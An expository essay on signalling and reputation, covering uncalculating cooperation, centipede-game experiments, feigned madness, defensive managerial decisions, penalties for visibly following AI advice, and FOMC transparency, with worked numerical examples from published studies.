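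People don't have to work this out consciously. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, as they might through learning or evolution, and the populations settled on the same outcomes. With the numbers above, never looking remains the best policy even if some partners are lenient, as long as at least 63 percent leave when they see an open envelope.

A helper who calculates is no problem if betrayal is never worth it to her or does little harm. If the chance of another round were 97 percent, the relationship would be worth 33 to her, more than the largest temptation, and she could look as often as she liked. If her partner lost only 5 when she let him down, he would gain overall even if she looked. It also matters whether a person is weighing the harm to others or to herself. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that voters want a politician to consider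 the likely deaths before invading another country, but not her own chances of re-election.

The argument depends on people being unable to look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that hesitation and questions often give people away. But in the example, a helper who could look unseen would earn twice as much as an honest one, so helpers have a strong incentive to learn how.

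Refusing to look can also waste opportunities. In the example, if the helper lets her partner down when the temptation is high, she gains 30 and he loses 20. If she could pay him 25 in compensation, each would end up with 5 instead of the 1 they get from cooperating, but she would have to look to propose it. Hoffman and colleagues argue similarly that people who support a taboo on even considering some trade-off gain trust for themselves, while the whole of society bears the losses.

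*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reaches the same conclusion without repeated interaction, because people who ignore the payoffs show that a large temptation will not sway them. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty may demand a visible sacrifice even from people who claim a legitimate excuse, and even if the sacrifice benefits nobody.

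### Whether observers reward it

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision, which would not be expected if they skipped the calculation only to save effort. Observers regarded people who cooperated without calculating as more trustworthy than those who calculated first, and they did turn out to be more trustworthy.

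Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure. The attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 54 percent of them. They tested only one result from each paper, so a failure doesn't show whether a paper's other findings would replicate.

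Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran a larger test in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, with about 2,600 people in the part that repeated the first experiment. Participants saw that someone had entrusted all her money to another player and got nothing back. They could give her 15 pence at a cost to themselves of 0 to 10 pence, and could check the exact cost before deciding. An observer then decided how much of a separate 10 pence to entrust to the participant. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the participant chose what share to return.

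When observers couldn't see whether participants checked the cost of helping, 78 percent checked it, compared with 69 percent when observers could see. Helpers who hadn't checked went on to return 48.7 percent of the money entrusted to them, compared with 43.5 percent for those who had, so not checking was a sign of trustworthiness. But observers entrusted 63.4 percent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6 percent to those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among observers who had understood the instructions very well, the difference was 5.6 percentage points and statistically significant.

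The observers may have had good reason to treat the two kinds of helper alike. Because the money tripled, they needed only a third of it back to break even, and both kinds returned much more than that on average. Calculating helpers were slightly less generous but still worth trusting. In Hoffman and colleagues' game, a partner cares whether the other player looks only because looking can lead to a disastrous betrayal. The stakes in this experiment were only pence, too little for a betrayal to be disastrous.

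An audience should also weaken the signal, because if people check less when they know someone is watching, some of those who don't check are doing so for show. Engeler and Raihani's figures for money returned combine people who were watched with people who weren't, so they don't show how reliable the signal is when people have a reason to fake it. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, found that observers allow for such faking. A generous choice persuaded them more if the giver had made it before learning that it might affect later trust than if it could have been strategic. Ungenerous participants who could lie about their choice did so, and then proved untrustworthy.

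### When everyone knows that everyone is rational

Observers may distrust a partner because they know she is rational, even if they never see her calculate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, their choices can't affect later play, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the 99th, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called *backward induction*. Two players who are certain of each other's rationality end up with 2,500 each, when cooperating throughout would have earned them 4,800 each.

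Players can escape mutual defection if each has some doubt about whether the other will always defect. Suppose each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other is a simple cooperator, who cooperates until someone defects against her and never again after that. If everyone except simple cooperators always defected, a player could cooperate in the first round to find out which type she faced. This would lose 13 if the other player defected, but gain an average of 23 for each remaining round if the other player was a simple cooperator. In a game of 12 rounds or more, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so defecting throughout is no longer stable.

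Rational players then have a reason to imitate the simple cooperator, because defecting would reveal that they are not one. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson studied this for players who might be following "tit for tat", a rule of copying the other player's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which players defect has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Two selfish people will therefore cooperate for most of a long game. They would lose this benefit if both could prove beyond doubt that they were rational.

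Experimenters have looked for this effect with the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns and each can stop the game or pass. In a version with six moves, the first player can stop at once and take 4, leaving 1 for the other. If she passes, the second player can take 8 and leave her 2. If he passes too, she can take 16 and leave him 4, and so on until the last move, when the second player can stop and take 128, leaving her 32, or pass and get 64 while she gets 256. A selfish player would stop at the last move, so the other should stop just before it, and backward induction again leads to the first move, where the first player should stop and take 4.

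In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69 percent of chess players, including every grandmaster who moved first, stopped at the first move of the centipede game when they played one another at tournaments. In the laboratory, about 3 percent of students stopped at once against other students, but about 30 percent did when they knew they were facing chess players. The students stopped sooner because they expected less cooperation from people known for thinking ahead, not because they had become better at reasoning, and both sides earned less as a result. The behaviour of AI agents may similarly depend on how rational they believe their opponents are.

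Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found nearly the opposite in 2011. Almost none of their chess players, and none of the grandmasters, stopped at the first move of the centipede game. The players also took turns adding small numbers to a running total, and whoever reached 100 won. This second game tests backward induction without requiring players to guess how selfish or clever their opponent is, because a player who reaches the right totals along the way wins whatever the other does. Many of the chess players solved it, but those who did were no more likely than the rest to stop early in the centipede game.

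The two studies' results may differ because a player's decision to stop depends on what she expects her opponent to do, as well as on her skill. With the payoffs above, even a player who understands backward induction perfectly should pass on the first move if she thinks the other player is more than one seventh likely to pass as well. Perhaps Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players expected one another to stop, and Levitt and colleagues' players did not. If so, a reputation for rationality lowers payoffs only where people take it to mean that cooperation will end immediately, and chess players don't always take it that way.

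### Threats and feigned madness

Doubt about someone's rationality can also make threats more believable. Suppose a man would gain 3,000 dollars by building a shed across his neighbour's boundary, but a lawsuit would cost him 9,000 dollars. Suing would cost her more than the land is worth. He will build if he knows she weighs costs and benefits, but if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she would sue out of anger, he won't, and she never has to pay for a lawsuit.

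The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such advantages in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a patient in a mental hospital who threatens to cut himself unless he gets his way. He can frighten the staff, who can do little to frighten him in return because he seems not to care about being hurt. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger the same way they describe their helper, as punishing without looking at what one stands to lose.

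Engeler and Raihani tested whether people win trust by punishing without checking the cost. Participants could pay to take money away from the player who had returned nothing, but they learned the exact cost only if they checked. When observers could see whether they checked, 54 percent did, compared with 67 percent when observers couldn't. But observers did not trust the punishers who hadn't checked any more than those who had, and the punishers who hadn't checked did not return significantly more money. Perhaps people were trying to look principled and failed. They may also have wanted to look dangerous, which could deter others without earning their trust, but the experiment did not measure deterrence.

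Political leaders have tried the same approach. Richard Nixon told an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, and called this his "madman theory". In October 1969 he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert that he expected Soviet intelligence to notice, but the alert brought no obvious concession.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus later compared leaders across many international disputes. She found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges in the first place. During a crisis, it sometimes also does harm, but may help under certain conditions. Survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz suggest that such a reputation can give a leader some bargaining advantage abroad but reduces support at home.

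The shed example shows one reason why madness may backfire. A threat works only if the other side expects to be safe after giving in. If the neighbour might sue the would-be builder even when he stays on his own land, her threat deters him only if building raises the chance of a lawsuit by more than about 33 percentage points. A neighbour who is 90 percent likely to sue if he builds, and 70 percent likely to sue if he doesn't, deters him less than one who is 40 percent likely to sue if he builds and never sues otherwise. A leader therefore needs to seem irrational about carrying out threats but entirely dependable about keeping promises, and few observers are likely to believe both of the same person.

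### When a better computer makes its owner worse off

Someone can also benefit from being known to find thinking difficult. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives an example in which two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1. If only one player factors it, the other gets 3. If neither does, both lose 10.

Suppose only the second player has a quantum computer that can factor the number. He knows the first player can't, so he does it himself, and the first player gets 3. If someone gives the first player the same computer, two further equilibria appear. In one, the first player factors the number and the second does nothing. In the other, each factors it with probability 11/13. The first player's expected payoff is only 1 in both. The old outcome is still possible, but he can no longer count on it, so he might sensibly refuse the free computer.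 Seeman also gives a game with a single equilibrium, in which an improvement of this kind is certain to lower the player's payoff, from 3 to 0, because a subsidy makes a different action attractive to him and his opponent takes advantage of the change.

A student who finds homework hard can be in the same position. Suppose two students share an assignment of ten questions and can't meet before the deadline. Each question completed earns both of them a point. Every question takes the first student effort worth 0.1 points, but the last three are so hard for the second that each takes him effort worth 1.1 points, more than he gains from it. He will never finish the assignment, so the first student does all ten questions and gets 9 points after subtracting her effort, while he gets 10 without doing any work. If he became as able as she is, she might leave the work to him, and he would then get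 9.

This gives people a reason to hide their ability, whereas Spence's job applicants get an education to prove theirs. In another of Seeman's examples, a school uses a test to choose students for an honours class, where they will have to work harder. Moderately able students could easily answer all ten questions, but they stop at six to stay in the regular class. The school never discovers this, because everyone it puts in the honours class passes.

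Seeman proves that a faster computer can't make a player worse off in equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In chess, for example, nobody else would have done the player's work for her. In other games, a player's improvement can hurt him only if others know about it. Seeman cites a proof by Abraham Neyman that extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the others don't know he has it. Similarly, if the first player in the factoring game hid his new computer, his opponent would still do the work, and the first player would still get 3.

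### Calculating people who cooperate

In other settings, people whose decisions are more rational cooperate more. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026), a University of Warwick study, tested this with 256 people at a laboratory in Nottingham. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, one of which would be randomly chosen to pay out. The researchers measured how consistent these choices were with maximising some stable set of preferences that never favoured a clearly worse gamble. They then divided participants into four groups by this score and had them play the prisoner's dilemma described above within their own group. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play another.

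At first there was no clear difference in how readily the most consistent quarter of people and the others cooperated. By the later games, the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80 percent of the time and the others about 50 percent. In the second half, the most consistent group departed from their estimated strategies 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for the rest. Such slips matter because a partner may mistake an accidental defection for a deliberate one and retaliate. If everyone slipped at their group's average rate, a pair from the consistent group would have an 82 percent chance of getting through four rounds without a slip, compared with 49 percent for a pair from the rest.

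The most consistent group also changed its strategies. By the second half, only 15 percent of its members seemed to defect whatever their partner did, compared with 40 percent of the others. Part of this difference probably comes from the partners, since everyone played within their own group and people learn more easily that cooperation is worthwhile when their partners make few mistakes.

These results fit the envelope game better than they may seem to. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 2 immediately but, with three further rounds expected on average, could lose 69 if her partner then stopped cooperating. The temptation was never large enough to make a calculating partner dangerous, and players could not reason backwards from the last round because they did not know which it would be. Under these conditions, a player should want a partner who works out what is in her own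 interest and does it without mistakes.

"Rational" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It refers to making consistent choices, which even a very generous person can do. In a 2020 study, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues found that ordinary people associate being rational with pursuing one's own preferences in an abstract, calculating way, and being reasonable with paying attention to the situation and to other people. In both North America and Pakistan, the two standards led people to different views of what good judgement requires in the prisoner's dilemma and in games about sharing money.

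A reputation for rationality might therefore undo some of the benefit of consistency. The participants in Nottingham knew only that their partners were in the room, not that the researchers had matched them by score. If they had heard that their partners were unusually rational, some might have expected selfishness and defected first, while others might have expected fewer mistakes and cooperated sooner. Telling half of the groups how the researchers had matched them would show which reaction is stronger.

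## Analysis for show, defensive choices and avoided tools in organisations

In the centipede game, students cooperated less with people who had a reputation for thinking ahead. Managers more often risk seeming to think too little, either because they decide quickly or on a hunch, or because they follow a computer's advice and so appear to have no judgement of their own. Much of what people do in organisations makes more sense as an attempt to avoid these impressions than as an attempt to decide well.

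### Information for show or for insurance

Organisations gather more information than they use and then ask for more, a pattern that Feldman and March (1981) set out to explain in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*. The marketing manager's sixty-page report fits this pattern. By the usual standard, an organisation should look for information only if it is precise, relevant and reliable enough to be worth the time and money needed to get it.

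Feldman and March argue that information has a symbolic use as well as a practical one. A board can see how much evidence a manager collected, but not how well she weighed it. Where people admire rational choice, she can show that she takes her job seriously by ordering and circulating studies. Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses their paper, notes that the volume of information then becomes a measure of competence, even when the decision-maker ignores all of it.

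Such a report is a weaker signal than the diploma in Spence's model. A manager charges a market study to her department, so it costs her little whether or not she is capable, and the board should learn little from it. But once every other manager brings a study, a manager without one will stand out.

Surplus information may also serve as insurance. Suppose a firm orders twenty background studies a year at 10,000 euros each. Nineteen turn out to be irrelevant, but the other prevents a mistake that would have cost 300,000 euros. The firm has spent 200,000 euros to save 300,000, and it could not have known in advance which study would matter. Unused reports are therefore only weak evidence of waste.

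The timing of a study is better evidence of the firm's motive. A firm that wants to protect itself against a bad decision will order the study before it decides, and will spend most on decisions that are expensive to reverse. If it wants to look rational, it can just as well order the study afterwards, and will do so mainly when outsiders are going to review the decision.

Many cases fall in between, because the study protects the manager, not the firm. Suppose a study costs 10,000 euros and has a 1 percent chance of preventing a loss of 300,000. Its expected value to the firm is only 3,000 euros, so the firm shouldn't buy it. But if the project fails, somebody will ask the manager why she didn't commission a study. She orders it because it protects her from blame and the firm pays for it. Hindsight adds to the incentive, because after a failure anyone can name the study that would have helped,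 while few people lose their jobs for ordering studies that didn't help.

Feldman and March interpreted other researchers' observations of organisations and did not measure how much of the surplus is for show. Both explanations are probably true of most firms, but nobody knows in what proportions.

### Hunches that nobody admits to

In *The Intelligence of Intuition*, Gigerenzer (2024) reports asking the principal of one of the world's largest consulting firms how often clients wanted support for a decision they had already made. On condition of anonymity, the principal put it at more than half of all customer contacts. This is one man's estimate. Advice that arrives after a decision can't improve it and can only protect whoever made it, but a client who has decided provisionally may still change course if the consultants find a serious problem.

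The decisions in question are often gut decisions. Executives privately told Gigerenzer that these make up about half of their important decisions. He defines an intuition as a feeling that is based on long experience, comes to mind quickly and has reasons the person cannot state. He says such feelings can be very good. Experienced handball players watched short scenes from top games and, when the picture froze, named the first move that came to mind. When they changed their minds after more time to study the picture, they mostly chose a worse move. Experienced golfers putted better with a few seconds than with unlimited time, while novices did better when they could take longer.

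A board cannot easily tell these two groups apart. An expert and a beginner who both say that a choice felt right have given it the same evidence, so it isn't foolish to demand reasons. The demand most hurts the managers with the best hunches, who must either give up a good method or disguise it. It is unclear how many such managers there are, since Gigerenzer himself says that good intuition requires feedback. A handball player sees within a second whether the throw went in, but an executive who approves a merger may wait years for a result and never find out what would have happened otherwise.

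Gigerenzer has noticed much less embarrassment about hunches in family businesses, whose owners risk their own money and plan a generation ahead. This is consistent with executives elsewhere hiding their hunches to protect their careers. But family firms are also smaller and older on average than many others, which could explain the difference, and Gigerenzer gives no figures for the comparison.

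### The option that is easiest to defend

A manager who hires consultants to justify the best option wastes the fee, but she does more damage if she gives that option up. In a *defensive decision*, someone believes that one option is best for the organisation but chooses another because it will protect her if things go wrong.

Even a moderate fear of blame can lead to a defensive choice. Suppose a new supplier has a 70 percent chance of delivering on time and the established supplier has a 60 percent chance. Success with either is worth 1 to the manager. If the new supplier fails, her colleagues will blame her for choosing it, and she loses *k*. If the established one fails, she loses only a fifth as much, because everybody uses it. The new supplier is then worth 0.7 − 0.3*k* to her and the established one 0.6 − 0.08*k*. She will choose the established supplier if *k* is above about 0.45,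 that is, if blame hurts her about half as much as success benefits her. This choice reduces the blame she can expect but raises the chance of failure from 30 to 40 percent.

Defensive decisions can be risky. Before the financial crisis of 2008, some investors bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying them. Like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, they took a risk that was bad for their clients but fairly safe for themselves.

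Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers across a large German public administration to find out how common defensive decisions are. They asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four fifths of the managers reported at least one, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions had been defensive. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

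Avoiding conflict accounted for 35 percent of the defensive decisions that managers described, and giving in to superiors for 19 percent. One manager had kept a senior colleague in the team to avoid a confrontation, despite being fairly confident that this would do serious harm. Sixteen months later, some services had stalled and other team members were looking for jobs elsewhere. Another had appointed an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an external one was better qualified. Few managers worried about lawsuits, the main fear of doctors who practise defensively.

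When Artinger and colleagues asked what would help, 49 percent of the answers were more information or more resources. The manager who kept the senior colleague already knew what to do, and another report would not have made the conversation easier. But it is more respectable to ask for information than for courage. This preference fits Feldman and March's argument that organisations gather information partly to signal that they make decisions rationally.

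All these figures rely on managers' own reports. Artinger and colleagues think the real numbers are higher, because people tend to play down embarrassing behaviour even in an anonymous survey. Each level of the hierarchy also received the invitation from the level above, and managers who expected bad news from their subordinates may not have forwarded it.

The survey may also overstate how common defensive decisions are. Its question began by telling managers that decisions in organisations are frequently defensive, which makes it easier to admit to such decisions and may lead people to see ordinary compromises as defensive. A decision with a "defensive component" may also fall short of being a defensive decision. Some of the examples barely fit the definition. One manager had stayed with a poor computer-support company because looking for another would have taken effort, which sounds more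 like inertia than self-protection. And a manager who says that the rejected option was better may be wrong. The survey is good evidence that managers often feel pushed away from the choice they prefer, but weaker evidence of how many decisions were worse as a result.

According to Gigerenzer, most of the managers he studied in large companies said that they made 30 to 40 percent of their important professional decisions defensively. A 2005 survey of 824 American physicians by David Studdert and colleagues found that 93 percent practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need.

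Nobody has a firm estimate of what defensive choices cost. For American health care, Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated about 46 billion dollars a year, or 2 to 3 percent of all spending, while Artinger and colleagues cite a figure of 30 percent from Jackson Healthcare, a staffing company. The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, probably because different things were counted. For example, a test that a doctor orders partly out of fear and partly out of curiosity could be counted as defensive or not.

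One cause of defensive decisions may be how teams respond to failure. Managers in the survey made fewer of these decisions in teams that learned from failures instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors in the survey together explained only about 13 percent of the differences between managers. The influence might also run the other way, since mistakes are harder to discuss in a team where people are protecting themselves.

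A later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), addressed this doubt by giving 315 managers in a large organisation different workplace scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when people in the team felt unsafe speaking up and the leader was not open and genuine. A genuine leader made up for an unsafe team but made no difference when the team was already safe. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the study's hypotheses seem to concern correlation, not cause. The scenarios partly answer this objection, because the researchers decided what kind of team each manager had to imagine. However, they only show what managers expect to do, and managers may act more defensively in practice.

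The same researchers estimated the organisation's missed opportunities at 10.8 percent of its annual revenue, which they describe as a first estimate. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study public officials who avoid useful decisions for fear of personal loss, partly by using data on insurance plans, which doesn't depend on officials admitting to it.

### Useful tools that look bad

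Artificial intelligence gives employees a new reason to make defensive choices. Unlike a colleague's advice in a meeting, an AI system's recommendations are permanently recorded, so others can check who followed them. A hospital can count how often a radiologist departs from the program's diagnosis, and a court can count how often a judge departs from a program's recommendation.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people follow good advice less when someone counts how often they follow it. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to each sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. After the worker chose a category for a picture, an AI program gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep their own or switch to the program's.

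The workers knew that the program was right 85 percent of the time. On their own they were right about 55 percent of the time, and none of them was more accurate than the program. They earned 10 dollars for the job, and 30 percent would get an offer to repeat it for 20 dollars. Their chances depended partly on a score from a human-resources specialist. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched answers. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be if rehired for the same task with the same AI help.

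| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all pictures) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The differences in switching and in final accuracy would each arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the small difference in first answers could easily be chance. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, with no clear gain in accuracy.

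The watched workers could have limited the damage by turning down only the program's doubtful suggestions, but they lost about as many correct answers as if they had refused advice at random. The program was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the workers' first answers. This whole advantage came from the 47 percent of pictures on which the program and the workers disagreed, so on those pictures its answer was about 63 points more likely to be right. The watched workers lost about 63 correct answers for every 100 switches they gave up, which matches that difference. Almog also simulated random refusals by cancelling 14 percent of the unwatched workers' switches. Their average gain from the program fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, compared with 20.3 for the watched workers.

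Half of the watched workers were reassured that the specialist already knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had good records on the platform. Almog expected this to make them less anxious about using the AI, since a few switches shouldn't harm someone whose quality is not in doubt. The reassurance made no difference, with switching falling by 4.6 points among workers who received it and 4.0 among those who didn't. Many workers later said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

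To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the hidden group, 11.9 percent chose confidence. The second group first learned that the feedback would also report whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 25.8 percent of them chose confidence. (About 30 percent objected to the disclosure, so Almog left it out for everyone.) The instructions had warned the second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which could have created some of the concern. But the warning didn't mention confidence, so it doesn't explain why more of them chose that over effort or skill.

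### Workers as judges of other workers

Judging by the workers' own opinions, the fear was realistic. Almog rehired 135 people, and 93 of those whose AI use had been visible also rated 20 profiles of other returning workers. Each profile showed a worker's accuracy and rate of AI use in the first job. The raters were more likely to be paired with someone they rated highly, and they earned 25 cents for each picture their partner got right in the second job, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy.

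One more percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point out of 100, and one more percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 raters whose ratings showed a clear effect of AI use, 69 gave lower scores for it. All of them had recently been judged in the same way themselves.

The raters' suspicion has some basis. Workers switch only after disagreeing with the AI, which is usually right, so frequent switching is a sign of poor first answers. That would matter a great deal in a job without AI. But the second job came with the same AI, and someone who starts badly and takes good advice can do as well there as someone who starts well. The raters might have reasoned that a score from 50 pictures is partly luck, since a typical worker's result could easily be 6 points too high or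 too low, and that skill would show in the long run. That could justify a small adjustment, but not obviously one against the workers who took the AI's advice.

On the raters' scale, the watched workers would have gained about 1.5 points by switching 4.3 points less often, but lost about 2.7 because their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. If the specialist's standards were like the raters', trying to look independent lowered the workers' scores. The workers may have expected a much harsher judge, or not realised how many correct answers they were giving up.

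The Upwork workers may instead have disliked being watched, even if it did not affect their chances. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same kind of task to 220 people who had no job offer to win. One randomly chosen picture decided whether they earned a $5 bonus, and everyone learned the result in a video call lasting a minute or two. Half knew that the caller would also tell them how their AI use compared with the average. Knowing this reduced their AI use by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7, the same loss as on Upwork. This group was also 55 percent more likely to report feeling uncomfortable about the call.

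A signalling model does not easily explain this result, because the caller's opinion couldn't affect anyone's pay. People seem to protect their image in the experiment out of a habit they learned elsewhere. The two experiments differ on who is most affected. Members of ethnic minorities reacted more strongly in the online study, whereas on Upwork Almog found no clear difference by ethnicity, gender, education or experience.

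### Who loses credit for using AI

Almog's raters saw how accurate each worker was, but colleagues and employers often know only that somebody uses AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied first impressions of AI users in four experiments with 4,439 people. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them this way.

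In the first experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected their colleagues to think them lazier and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, help from a person or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

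In the third experiment, more than 1,700 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. They knew that how much real money they earned would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI themselves tended to avoid the daily users, while managers who used it often tended to prefer them. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI depended on the task. Participants saw AI users as a poor fit for a job such as writing notes by hand, but as a slightly better fit than other candidates for sending personalised emails, where AI is clearly useful.

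This last result seems to conflict with Almog's, where raters marked people down for using AI even though it plainly suited the task. One difference is that an applicant who writes emails with AI has chosen a tool, while an Upwork worker who switched had given up an answer they had already committed to. Falk and Zimmermann found, with estimates of the letter *e*, that people avoid being seen to change their answers. Almog's raters also knew each worker's results, so once they had given credit for accuracy, they could learn from AI use only how much of that accuracy was the worker's own.

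Reif and colleagues' explanation is roughly that AI reduces the effort and ability needed to do something well, so a good result no longer reveals much about the person. Suppose half of all programmers are able, and that without AI the able ones write good code 80 percent of the time and the rest 40 percent. Good code then raises the chance that its author is able from 50 to 67 percent. If the figures with AI are 90 and 80 percent, good code raises the chance to only 53 percent. The AI user therefore looks less able than someone who wrote equally good code without AI, even if the reviewer has no prejudice against AI and no reason to think that weaker programmers use it more.

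An employer who hires on that impression will choose badly. If both programmers keep working as before, the one without AI has a 67 percent chance of writing good code next time, and the one with AI has an 85 percent chance. The reviewer estimated how able each programmer is without AI, which matters only if they will have to work without it.

Such judgements may considerably affect people in a real profession. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers rated engineers as 9 percent less competent when they believed the engineers had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The programming example can't explain this difference, and Reif and colleagues did not see it in their own experiments. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a University of Kent page,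 describes far less criticism of using AI for technical tasks such as writing code than for personal ones, where using it suggests that someone doesn't care.

Reif and colleagues' evaluators were all strangers who judged people from a short description. Reif thinks the penalty may be weaker among colleagues who know each other. Almog's failed reassurance gives reason to doubt this, although a sentence about a good record is a poor substitute for years of working together. The results for frequent users suggest that the penalty may also fade as more people use AI. The experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and attitudes may have changed since.

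Following a program is sometimes safer for one's reputation. Almog cites evidence from Alex Albright that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges who make a visible mistake, since they can put part of the blame on the algorithm they followed. Whether people use a tool too little or too much then depends on which error would embarrass them more. Almog also mentions a study of child-protection workers by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, in which an algorithm did improve decisions. Managers had encouraged staff to consult it during team meetings and trained them in what it could and couldn't do. Almog suggests that this may have removed the stigma of using it, though the training could have helped for simpler reasons.

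### When a committee's words become public

Keeping the tool's use private would have helped Almog's workers, who decided alone. When a committee decides, openness can change both how its members prepare and what they dare to say. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is an unusually clear case. Its staff had long taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 the members learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

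Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what members said before and after 1993. They used software that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together, and measured how many topics each member raised and how closely members' remarks resembled one another. Other things also changed after 1993, so a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of publication. They therefore looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones, because newcomers have more of their reputation still to make.

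The newcomers did change more. In each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members can prepare, newer members covered more subjects and used more figures once they knew that outsiders would read their words. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they joined in less, kept to fewer subjects and sounded more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. In a 2015 summary, Hansen and colleagues described the debate as better informed but more sterile.

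Both changes follow from the theory of reputational concern. In Holmstrom's model, a manager works harder when others are judging her ability, while in Prat's, a doctor ignores what she knows when others can see what she does. Prat also co-wrote this study, and its data could have contradicted either idea.

To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how much the subjects they raised turned up later in what others said. The newer members' influence grew after 1993, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the extra conformity. But a member can influence what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, and the measure doesn't show whether its interest rate decisions got better. It also covers only what members said on tape. If they began to settle disagreements by telephone beforehand, the transcripts would make the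 committee's debates look more sterile than they were.

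## Signs of competence that can be produced without the competence

The marketing manager in the catalogue example spent a month on her sixty-page report. With a language model, she could now produce one in an afternoon, and so could a manager who knows nothing about customers. The board used to start with a probability of one half that a manager was able, and raise it to two thirds on seeing a long report. If 95 percent of able managers and 95 percent of the others bring one, the probability stays at one half. The report may be as good as ever, but it no longer helps the board judge whether the manager is able.

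### When a credential gets cheaper

Spence's schooling example shows how a fall in cost can stop a signal from working. Education of level *y* costs less able applicants *y* and able ones *y*/2, so a requirement of 1.5 keeps out the less able, who would gain only 1 by meeting it. If both costs fall tenfold, to *y*/10 and *y*/20, meeting the requirement costs the less able 0.15 and the able 0.075. Everyone then meets it, and the employer can no longer tell the two groups apart.

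The employer can respond by requiring more education. Less able applicants will spend at most 1 on the credential, which now buys them an education level of 10, while the same amount buys able applicants a level of 20. Any requirement between 10 and 20 therefore separates the two groups. At 15, an able applicant spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, as before. Cheaper education saves applicants nothing in this model because able applicants must still spend enough to deter the others from copying them.

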